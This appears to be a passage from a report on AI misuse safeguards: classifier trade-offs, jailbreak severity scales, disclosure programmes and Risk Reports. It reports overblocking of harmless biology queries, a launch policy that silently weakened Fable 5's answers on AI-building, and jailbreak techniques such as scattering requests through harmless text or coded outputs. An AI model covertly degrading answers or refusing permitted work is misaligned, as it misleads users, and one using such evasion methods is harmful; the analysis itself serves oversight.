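The researchers also measured what each layer added, using a sample of prompts from the bounty. With only the model's safety training, about 14% of attacks succeeded. Adding a classifier on requests reduced this to 2%, and adding a second classifier on answers reduced it to 0.5%. The second classifier stopped far fewer attacks than the first, but it stopped most of those that remained.

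### Whether better methods remove the trade-off

Changing a classifier's threshold lets a developer reduce either missed jailbreaks or false positives, but increases the other. A better classifier can reduce both. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers and classifiers trained on more data generally caught more jailbreaks at the same false-positive rate.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, went further and redesigned the system after finding two weaknesses in it. Attackers could scatter the pieces of a request through harmless text for the model to reassemble, or get it to answer in coded language that looked innocent. Both tricks made the model less capable. In a test of two such attacks, accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. The difference worried the researchers because it suggested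 that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

To catch these attacks, the researchers built an "exchange classifier", which reads each answer together with the request that produced it. It cost 50% more than the old system. They then put a cheaper classifier in front, so that only about 10% of traffic reached the exchange classifier. In the final version, they replaced the cheaper classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on the numbers a model already produces internally as it writes. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

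The table gives the results Cunningham and colleagues reported. A serious jailbreak is one that drew reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the old system | Serious jailbreaks found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
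| Two-stage system | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

The final system is better than the old one in every column, so the new design probably improved the trade-off. The clearest gain is in cost. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds roughly 1% to the computing cost of running Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the system it described in 2025.

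The improvement in robustness is harder to establish because serious jailbreaks were so rare. At the old system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The systems also protected different models, and the researchers changed the questions and prizes along the way. Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but skilled attackers outside it did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The absence of a universal jailbreak in the final system's bounty is therefore only moderately reassuring.

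Refusals also fell by less than the 87% Anthropic reports. That figure compares rates of 0.38% and 0.05%, which come from different traffic and thresholds. In the researchers' own comparison, the old system refused 0.073% of traffic, which makes the drop about a third. The final system refused more traffic than the two-stage system it replaced, which its designers accepted in return for much lower computing costs.

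### The classifier safety margin

Anthropic blocks some probably harmless requests on purpose, and these requests make up its classifier safety margin. In the invented example, choosing setting B widens the margin. Anthropic sorts hacking-related requests into four categories and uses the margin mainly in the two less dangerous ones.

The most dangerous category, prohibited use, covers work that helps attackers far more than defenders, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a water supply. The classifiers are supposed to block all of it. The next category, high-risk dual use, includes writing exploits and breaking into networks. Professionals do this every day to test security with the owner's permission, but criminals use the same techniques. A request rarely proves that the user has permission, so Anthropic blocks this category in Fable 5 until it has better ways to check who is asking.

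Low-risk dual use includes scanning publicly accessible systems and finding vulnerabilities that other tools could also find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but blocks a large fraction as part of the margin. The last category is benign use, such as debugging, installing patches or studying for a security certificate. The classifiers shouldn't block these requests, but sometimes do because of the margin.

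These boundaries depend partly on what competitors' models can do. Anthropic treats finding a vulnerability as low-risk if other widely available models could find it, and as high-risk if they couldn't. Anthropic can therefore class the same request as less risky after another company releases a better model. Anthropic has also moved the boundary itself. Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, allows everyone to search source code for vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

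For Fable 5, Anthropic made the safety margin much larger than in any previous launch. The model is the same as Mythos 5, which the company considers better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards by moving staff from other teams. This labour adds to the cost of robustness, but figures for computing and refusals don't include it.

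Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Users in other fields got the model sooner, but the block made it much less useful to people with biology questions.

Users soon noticed the safeguards on Claude Fable 5. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" was enough to send a user to a weaker model. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", according to Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures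 and safeguards* (2026) reports that the founder of a company that routes requests between models said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. Anthropic loses revenue when customers leave, and if they move to a model with weaker safeguards, some of the safety benefit is lost too.

Anthropic has since both tightened and loosened its classifiers. The classifier it retrained in June, while the model was suspended, blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon reported, but it also flags more harmless coding requests. In August the company rewrote its biology rules to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the biology classifier. In its tests, the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Axios reports that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with the September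 release.

The biology update may have improved the trade-off between catching harmful requests and avoiding false positives, since more detailed rules should help a classifier tell a student from a weapons developer. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, but it did not publish the share of harmful requests the classifier misses. A classifier that had only become more lenient would also produce fewer false positives. Testing both versions on the same harmful requests would help show which explanation is right.

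### Counting the harmless requests that safeguards block

Published refusal rates can differ widely because they measure different things. Cunningham and colleagues' final system refused 0.05% of requests. Fable 5 at launch fell back to a weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's account in CMOtech UK.

Part of the gap comes from counting sessions rather than requests. A session can contain many requests, and it counts as affected if even one is blocked. If every session had 20 requests and blocks were independent, blocking 0.26% of requests would affect 5% of sessions. Blocks probably cluster, because someone who asks one question about viruses is likely to ask another.

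How much a safeguard reduces usefulness also depends on the subject. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, so a biology teacher might have found the model almost useless in launch week, while an accountant might never have seen a block. Sharma and colleagues found a milder version of this in their own system, where false positives were more noticeable on chemistry questions. Testers can show these differences by reporting each subject separately, as *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* does for harmless multiple-choice questions. Its rates describe the classifier only at the time of testing, and Anthropic can change the classifier without changing the model. The rates also don't measure how often ordinary users were blocked, because most people don't use a chatbot mainly to answer exam questions.

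Refusal rates from real traffic also include requests that the classifier was right to block. Cunningham and colleagues' figure is the share of all requests that the system flagged during a month-long trial. Attacks are rare, so most of the flagged requests were probably harmless, and the figure is likely to overstate the false positive rate only slightly. People would have to read a sample of the flagged conversations to measure the difference.

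Complaints can help locate false positives, but only if users know that a safeguard has acted. At launch, Fable 5 also had a restriction on requests about building advanced AI systems. It still answered them, but the answers were deliberately weakened, with no notice to the user. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic. Goldman reports that after researchers protested, the company apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" and decided to make the restriction visible. Under the original policy, a researcher who received a poor answer could not have known whether a safeguard or an ordinary mistake had caused it, so complaints would have undercounted the false positives.

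### Alternatives to a stricter setting for everyone

A developer can reduce the harm from each false positive by sending the blocked request to a weaker model. Fable 5 does this openly. At launch it passed flagged requests to Opus 4.8, and biology requests now go to Opus 5. In the invented example, suppose that a fallback answer is a tenth as bad for a harmless user as an outright refusal. Setting B is then worth using if missing one harmful request is worse than about 1,000 refusals, down from 10,000 without the fallback.

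thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, uses this point to defend the strict launch settings. Without them, Anthropic would not have released the model, so users who complained about getting Opus 5% of the time would have had it 100% of the time. This is a good argument for most programmers. It offers little to a virologist, since nearly all of a virologist's questions still go to the weaker model.

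Sending risky requests to a weaker fallback model reduces risk only if that model can't do the same damage, so a developer has to test the fallback as well as the main model. When Anthropic examined the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, it found that Opus 4.8 could identify them too, so sending those requests to Opus 4.8 would not have kept the information from an attacker. This mattered little in that case because Anthropic considered the vulnerabilities routine.

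Verified access deals more directly with requests that are legitimate from one person and dangerous from another. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic gives vetted people and organisations direct access to the version with looser safeguards. It has a verification programme for the life sciences and, when it released the models, planned to open one for cybersecurity soon. If verification removed 30,000 of setting B's 50,000 daily false positives, B would block 10,000 more harmless requests a day than A, or 2,500 for each additional harmful request caught. This assumes that no attackers get through the vetting.

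Attackers might still get past user vetting, for instance by stealing a verified user's account. Vetting also takes time and staff, and an independent researcher may find it harder to prove a legitimate purpose than an employee of a large laboratory. Having the model ask users whether they have permission can't replace vetting, because the model may accept claims it can't verify. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 did so somewhat more readily than Opus 5.

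Developers can also let customers use a dangerous capability only for a narrow purpose. Anthropic's Claude Security product uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggest patches, which a person then reviews. Every customer on Anthropic's enterprise plan can use it without direct access to the model. The product supports defensive work, but an attacker who obtained someone else's code could still use a list of its vulnerabilities.

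Removing some of an assistant's tools can limit the harm from prompt injection, but it also makes the assistant less useful. If an assistant can read web pages but can't send email, an attacker who hijacks it can't make it email the user's files to a stranger, but the user can't have it send messages either. A developer can recover some of that convenience by letting the assistant draft messages for the user to approve, though people who approve dozens of messages a day may stop reading them carefully.

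Developers can also release a model in stages. Anthropic first gave its Mythos-class model to a handful of organisations because it considered no existing safeguards sufficient for wider use. It released a public version less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The delay gave engineers time to improve the safeguards and defenders a head start, but other users had to wait for access.

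A limited first stage reveals less about how the safeguards will perform in public, because vetted organisations have little reason to attack the model and a security team's requests are very different from those of millions of ordinary users. It was only after Fable 5's public launch that Amazon's researchers reported a way around its safeguards and users found that they couldn't ask the model what protein is.

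## How a known exploit is rated and who must be told

When someone reports a jailbreak, the developer has to decide how quickly to respond and whom to tell. An engineer can deal with a trick that makes a model swear, but a technique that lets strangers attack a power grid should be reported the same day to senior executives and probably the government. Most reports fall between these extremes, and two competent engineers can disagree about the same one. A severity rating gives them common criteria, so that how far a report is escalated depends less on who reads it first.

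Without such criteria, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about the Amazon researchers' jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow, and its severity was still contested two weeks after the government imposed export controls. Citing POLITICO, Компьютерное Обозрение's Ukrainian report *Уряд США та Anthropic розробляють єдині стандарти безпеки АІ* adds that both sides agreed the government had no clear way to assess such incidents. They then began to work on shared criteria for when the government should step in.

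### How software security rates a flaw

Security teams have long rated flaws in ordinary software on a shared scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). An analyst answers a fixed set of questions about a flaw, such as whether an attacker can reach it over the internet, whether the attacker needs an account or needs a victim to click on something, and how much the attacker could then read, alter or shut down. A formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as high, and scores of 9.0 or above count as critical.

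Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021, had a CVSS base score of 10.0. It was in Log4j, a free component that many programs used to keep logs. An attacker who got such a program to log a specially written line of text could run their own code on the server, without an account or any help from a victim. The base score describes the flaw itself, so it is still 10.0 even though most organisations patched the flaw long ago. CVSS has separate metrics for whether attackers are exploiting a flaw and for how much damage it could do in a particular organisation.

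Many organisations skip those extra metrics and treat the base score as a measure of urgency. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, this led to years of badly ordered repairs, as teams rushed to fix severe flaws that nobody was exploiting. The article also reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS scores. CISA now uses a decision tree called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, which considers factors such as active exploitation. Developers who adopt a similar score for jailbreaks could easily repeat the mistake if they set deadlines by the score alone.

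### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking, which it had worked on with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor finds the level by scoring the jailbreak on four axes.

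Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, such as vulnerability scanners, public exploit kits and other AI models. A jailbreak gets the top score of 4 if misuse would have severe consequences and the jailbreak either produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts. The score is lower if the model produces many wrong answers and the attacker needs expertise to pick out the good ones. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a jailbreak can also count as a gain if it reduces the expertise, time or resources attackers need for something they could already do. If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops there and rates the finding CJS-0.

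Breadth is the number of different targets and tasks the same technique works on. A jailbreak that exposes a single vulnerability scores 0.

Ease of weaponization measures how little effort it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack. A jailbreak that works on the first or second try scores high, and one that needs skilled prompting and many retries scores low. This rating concerns skill with language models, whereas capability gain concerns skill in hacking. A jailbreak might therefore require a skilled prompter but produce output that only a novice hacker would find useful.

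Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A published jailbreak gets the highest score, while one that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, can score 0. A confidentiality agreement can therefore lower a jailbreak's rating even though the jailbreak works as well as before, and a leak could quickly raise it.

The assessor adds the four scores to get an initial level. Adding makes sense if each extra point multiplies the danger by a similar factor, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original quantities. For example, a jailbreak that becomes twice as useful and twice as easy to obtain becomes four times as dangerous. Capability gain needs its own rule because the product is zero when attackers gain nothing, but the sum would still include points for breadth, ease and publicity.

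Addition also lets a high score on one axis offset a low score on another. Suppose a secret jailbreak scores 4 for capability gain, 1 for breadth, 1 for ease and 0 for discoverability, while a well-known trick with a small benefit scores 1, 1, 2 and 2 on the same axes. Both total 6, so they start at the same level, though most security teams would worry far more about the secret jailbreak.

Anthropic lets assessors raise the initial level in such cases, for example when the jailbreak has already revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, when engineers can't fix the jailbreak soon, or when it becomes much worse combined with another open finding. Assessors may not lower the level, so a manager can't overrule an inconvenient result at the end, but an assessor can still choose low scores at the start. The capability gain score matters most here because a zero on it determines the whole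 rating.

### The same behaviour at level 4 and level 0

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have received a severe rating because it would have given attackers a way into a vast number of systems before defenders knew there was anything to repair. If someone jailbreaks a present-day model and it finds the same flaw, the rating is CJS-0 because every scanner already detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero.

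This is sensible for a team deciding what to fix first, because an engineer who spent a week stopping a model from finding Log4Shell would barely hinder attackers. The same reasoning supports Anthropic's view of the Amazon report, since even Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model, could reproduce the report's one exploit demonstration.

But a rating that depends on other tools can fall without anyone fixing anything. Suppose a jailbreak of one company's model is rated high in March because no other public system can do what it unlocks. In September, a competitor releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards. The jailbreak's capability gain drops, and so does its rating, though it still works and attackers now have two models to choose from. The lower rating is a fair measure of how much this particular jailbreak adds, but the public may be in more danger than before.

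The problem gets worse if assessors include what other models do when jailbroken in the baseline. If the same technique works on two equally capable models, each company could cite the other's model and rate its own jailbreak at zero, and neither would have a reason to fix it first. Limiting the baseline to what attackers can get without that technique would prevent this.

Log4Shell is also an unusually favourable example, because defenders had the tools that made it easy to find too, and a patch exists. Attackers' tools can spread without helping defenders. For instance, criminals already sell attacks that knock websites offline, so a jailbreak that helps with such an attack may add little to what attackers can already do, but the sale of these attacks doesn't make websites any better protected.

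Companies could keep the moving baseline and avoid most of the confusion by recording a jailbreak's rating at discovery, its current rating, the reason for the change and whether the jailbreak still works. Readers could then tell whether the rating fell because the company fixed the jailbreak or because a competitor made progress.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

Later in 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, released version 1.0 of a similar scale, the Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari's *Explained* lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the forum's members. Like the earlier scale, the framework covers only hacking. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* finds it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft, but could not confirm that Anthropic was involved in developing it.

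Assessors score each of four components from 0 to 3. Capability gain and scope make up severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery make up likelihood. The table shows both ends of each component's scale, as Tom's Hardware describes them.

| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond existing models and tools | Similar to the model with no safeguards |
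| Capability scope | One action or target, with no way to adapt it | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack, without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer it throughout | A novice can run it with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The combined score gives a rating from low to critical, and capability gain limits how far the other components can raise or lower it. This should make a trivial but famous trick less likely to rank alongside a secret and powerful one. A zero means that developers should handle the jailbreak under their ordinary policies, though the Forum stresses that it can still be harmful.

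The Forum kept the moving baseline, so a zero in 2026 may not mean the same as a zero in 2028. Its members already knew that choosing a baseline was difficult. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called it an open question that might need a common approach across the industry.

Version 1.0 is a draft for comment until 21 December, and the Forum advises against relying on it before then, so it has supporters but no real adopters yet. Anthropic's own scale is closer to practical use, since the company designed it to measure the jailbreaks that researchers send to its reporting programme, according to *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026) on the Spanish security blog El lado del mal.

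### Objections from outside

Resilient Cyber's main technical objection is that Anthropic's four axes leave out where the model is running. The same jailbreak can do far more harm in an agent that can change a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. Developers can't know every customer's set-up, so customers would have to adjust the rating themselves. Resilient Cyber expects most of them not to, as happened with CVSS.

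A scale built around an attacker's capabilities is especially poor at rating prompt injection because it barely accounts for what the assistant can access. Someone who hijacks an email assistant may learn nothing new about hacking, yet can use its access to steal the user's files. A company that sells agents therefore needs a second rating based on what the agent can read and do.

Some existing scores also point in a different direction from Anthropic's. 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI models, uses its own formula to triage hundreds of submissions a month, according to 0DIN's *JEF Framework Expansion*. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives the calculation:

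score = 10 × (0.25 × share of vendors affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.30 × share of subjects it works on + 0.30 × quality of the output)

In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak that affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects and produces output of 80% quality scores 6.95. If it affected every vendor and every model, it would score 8.4. On Anthropic's scale, a technique that unlocks the same abilities in every developer's models could get a lower rating than one that works on a single advanced model. 0DIN's score is more useful for coordinating repairs across the industry, and Anthropic's for judging what attackers would gain from a release.

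The other common objection is that developers are writing the scale that others will use to judge them. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* describes the Amazon jailbreak as minor, as Anthropic does, but presents the scale as part of an attempt to set rules for the whole industry. Resilient Cyber calls for an independent body to maintain the scale and suggests OWASP, a security nonprofit that is developing its own scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The author discloses that he is a founding member of that project.

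Anthropic concedes that any scoring method will be imperfect, and has invited criticism from academics, civil society and governments. Moving the work to the Frontier Model Forum would address the complaint that one company is in charge, but would do little about the conflict of interest, because the Forum's members make the models that people jailbreak.

### Who may accept a risk at each level

In the US military, a risk's rating determines how senior an official must be to accept it. Under the military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E (2012, amended 2023), engineers place each hazard in one of four severity categories, from negligible to catastrophic, and estimate its probability, from improbable to frequent. A matrix converts each combination into a rating of low, medium, serious or high.

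Under the Defense Department's long-standing rules, a programme manager can accept a low or medium risk. A serious risk has to go to the programme executive officer, who oversees several programmes, and a high risk to the top acquisition official of the military service. Before anyone accepts a serious or high risk, a representative of the equipment's users must formally agree.

Suppose a fault could kill an aircraft's crew. If engineers judge the probability to be remote, the risk is rated serious. If new tests raise the probability one step, to occasional, the rating becomes high, and the programme executive officer can no longer make the decision, however confident that officer is that the aircraft is safe.

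Civilian agencies use a different arrangement for their computer systems, set out in SP 800-37 from NIST, the US standards institute, and last revised in 2018. Each system has an authorizing official, a senior person who takes responsibility for running it at a stated level of risk. Staff can prepare the evidence and recommend a decision, but the official can't delegate the decision. The official may reject the system or approve it with conditions and an end date. The agency must then report the decision and any significant weaknesses to its designated officials.

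An AI developer could combine the two approaches. A safeguards manager might accept a CJS-1 jailbreak, a named executive a CJS-3, and only the chief executive a CJS-4, with each acceptance expiring on a set date. But a change in the baseline could then change who has to approve a jailbreak. One that needed an executive's approval in March might need only a manager's in September because a competitor had caught up. Tying approval to ratings would also give a team in a hurry to launch a reason to argue for a lower rating.

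MIL-STD-882E offers a partial remedy by having engineers keep the first assessment of each hazard as a fixed baseline and track later assessments against it, so a reviewer can see what changed and why. A developer could also require whoever had to accept the original rating to approve any downgrade that doesn't come from a fix.

### What AI developers publish about escalation

The triggers that AI developers publish mostly concern what a model can do. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes an emerging consensus among the Forum's members on capability thresholds for hacking, along with ways to test for them and manage the risks. A company can use such a threshold to determine months before a launch that a model needs stronger safeguards. The threshold is less useful when a tester breaks those safeguards three days before the launch,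 because finding an exploit doesn't change the model's capabilities.

Unlike most developers, Anthropic has published some commitments specific to jailbreaks. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic says it will begin deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. It is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It has also promised to notify the US government of "significant" jailbreaks and to share the new safeguards so that officials can test them.

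Those commitments leave out much of what an escalation rule needs. Anthropic doesn't define "significant" by a CJS level or set a deadline for telling the government. Its two posts on the subject don't specify who may accept a jailbreak at each level or which findings should delay a launch. The company may well have internal rules on this, but outsiders can't check whether it follows them.

Other large developers appear to publish less. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, complain that developers often grade jailbreaks against private criteria that differ between companies, so one company's top-severity finding "might barely raise an eyebrow" at another. No large developer seems to have published a table like the military's, linking the severity of a jailbreak to the rank of the person who can accept the risk.

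Public rules on who must be told are more precise, but they generally apply after harm has occurred. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that tests AI models, draws mainly on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign the code agree to report serious incidents within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. These deadlines don't apply to a jailbreak that a tester finds before anyone has misused it.

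### Findings that arrive from outside

A company can rate only the jailbreaks it hears about, and many developers make them hard to report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete ways to report them. Both run bounties for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but a researcher has to apply, sign a confidentiality agreement and accept a grade based on criteria they can't see. El lado del mal notes that OpenAI's general bug bounty for ChatGPT still excludes jailbreaks.

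Anthropic's newer programme, for jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with hacking, is more open. It runs on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, and anyone can submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement. Researchers may tell other affected companies, and may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The programme doesn't pay, which could put off the best researchers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between Anthropic's two programmes to outside pressure after the government's intervention, since biological and chemical weapons are at least as dangerous as hacking.

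Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws, where they have such programmes. Google argues that fixing this kind of problem takes long-term work across several disciplines, and directs people to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found that they could report a single bad answer but not describe a technique. They also received no acknowledgement of their report. SpaceXAI provides an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and says he received only an automated reply.

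Both men have a stake in the subject. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, and Barton-Cooper is describing his own treatment. But a company could easily disprove a claim that it hadn't answered a report. Their explanation for the silence is also plausible. A written record that a company knew about a danger could help someone sue it for negligence, so its lawyers may prefer that nobody replies.

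Many jailbreaks work on several developers' models, but the confidentiality terms of a bounty may stop a researcher from warning anyone except the company that runs it. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to share such information with each other, though how much they use the agreement isn't public. A company that finds a flaw in a competitor's model can also report it to the government, which may then act before the developer agrees there is a problem, as happened with Fable 5.

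Developers close some reports without rating them because they consider the behaviour normal. Anthropic publishes Claude's system prompts, the standing instructions that shape its answers, and doesn't treat it as a security problem when someone gets Claude to reveal them. The hacker's disputed jailbreak of Fable 5 was a harder case. Anthropic dismissed it because the technique did not bypass the model's safety classifiers, according to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic may be right, but an answer can be dangerous regardless of which safeguard failed to stop it, or whether any safeguard was meant to.

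Closing a report as expected behaviour has a greater effect than giving it a low rating, because a report with no severity level may never reach the people who review a release, and they would have no reason to ask about it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that researchers be able to appeal a rating to an independent expert. The company's leaders would have to sign any decision to override the expert, and the override would appear in published statistics. They eventually want an outside clearinghouse to receive reports, rate them and notify every affected company, much as the CERT Coordination Center has done for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models into that centre's existing process, though developers can still choose whether to respond.

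## The documents that put the remaining risk before reviewers

People who approve a release rely largely on documents in which others summarize weeks of testing. A jailbreak that took an expert 30 hours to find may get one sentence or be left out. OpenAI and Anthropic write several kinds of these documents for different readers, so a known weakness can be prominent in one and missing from another.

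### OpenAI's Capabilities and Safeguards Reports

OpenAI assesses what a model can do before assessing how well the company can prevent misuse. Under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff run automated tests for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. They put the results into a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to interpret them. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, uses the report to judge whether the model has reached a threshold that calls for stronger safeguards.

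If it has, staff also write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways someone could cause severe harm with the model in the planned release and match each one to the safeguards against it. They then describe how well those safeguards work, how much risk remains, and any notable limitations in the information. A jailbreak testers found belongs in the evidence about the safeguards and should also raise the estimate of the remaining risk.

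OpenAI suggests several claims that could support a release despite the danger of misuse. Malicious users may be unable to use the model's dangerous ability, monitoring may stop them before they do too much harm, or the company may give access only to people it trusts. AISI's universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 were strong evidence that malicious users could get its help with hacking, so the case for releasing it to the public had to depend more on monitoring.

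OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, sets a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident. A jailbreak that helped criminals cause $5 billion of damage could therefore count as a severe risk for regulators and still fall below the level that a Safeguards Report has to address.

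OpenAI expects most deployments to need few new safeguards and little testing beyond what it did for earlier ones. Reusing earlier work saves effort when two models are similar, but a jailbreak that was nearly worthless against a weak model could be dangerous against a stronger one with the same safeguards.

OpenAI employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. For major releases, the company promises to publish its capability results, the reasoning behind its decision and, for models above the threshold, information about the safeguards. It may redact or summarise all of this, and it doesn't promise to publish the Capabilities Report or Safeguards Report itself.

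### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's Risk Reports cover the whole company rather than a single launch. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes one every three to six months. Each report covers every model that was publicly available on a date no more than 30 days before publication, and some models that only staff can use.

For each type of catastrophe, Anthropic has to describe how its models might contribute to it, what they can do, which safeguards are in place and how well these work. It then estimates the remaining risk and explains whether the benefits justify it. It also has to disclose notable cases where its safeguards differed from those described in the previous report.

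Specialists at Anthropic draft the report, and colleagues look for gaps in it. After the chief executive and another senior official approve it, the report goes to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in governing the company. At least 200 employees can read the full text, and other staff with ordinary clearance get a lightly redacted version. In the public version, Anthropic discloses each redaction and tries to give a brief reason for it.

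A jailbreak that testers find three days before a launch might not appear in a Risk Report for months. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis for significantly more capable models, but not for every release. Jailbreaks that help with hacking may never appear, because the reports are organised around four other dangers: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI, and automated research. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August 2026 edition, thezvi (2026) found it odd to leave hacking out. The omission is awkward for outsiders because the jailbreak that led to US export controls on Fable 5 concerned hacking.

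### One weakness in two Risk Reports

In February 2026, Anthropic judged the risk that its models would help someone make known chemical or biological weapons to be "very low but not negligible". Its *Risk Report* (2026) based this rating partly on the company's real-time classifiers. Anthropic cited bug bounties and red-teaming as tests of the classifiers, and said staff manually vetted users exempt from them.

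At the time, the classifiers weren't running on the platforms where Anthropic's contractors converse with its models and rate the answers. This gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these classifiers, until April 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in its August edition that about 50,000 people had access without the classifiers and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, and many of those vendors had no screening that could stop even relatively unsophisticated attackers.

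An internal setting had turned off both blocking and logging, so none of these conversations reached a reviewer. The bug bounties and red-teaming that Anthropic cited in February had tested whether people could get past the classifiers, which a contractor with bad intentions would not have needed to do.

Anthropic later had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, check every message people had sent during the period for misuse, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations covered information with both harmless and harmful uses.

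This is good evidence about the 62 transcripts but weaker evidence about the red-teaming ones. Anthropic conceded in a footnote that, before April 2026, a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, for instance as a red-teamer. That person's dangerous questions would have looked like ordinary work. A sample of 30 of the 378 transcripts contained no misuse, but at 95% confidence there could still be as many as about 35 cases among all 378. A reviewer would also want to know how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 failed to flag.

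Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. This fits its view that a novice would need dozens of answers over several weeks, although a contractor could have held many short conversations. It also admitted that in February it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and that finding this gap made it more likely that there were others it didn't know about. It revised its rating of February's risk from very low to low, which ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) calls a "quiet retroactive downgrade".

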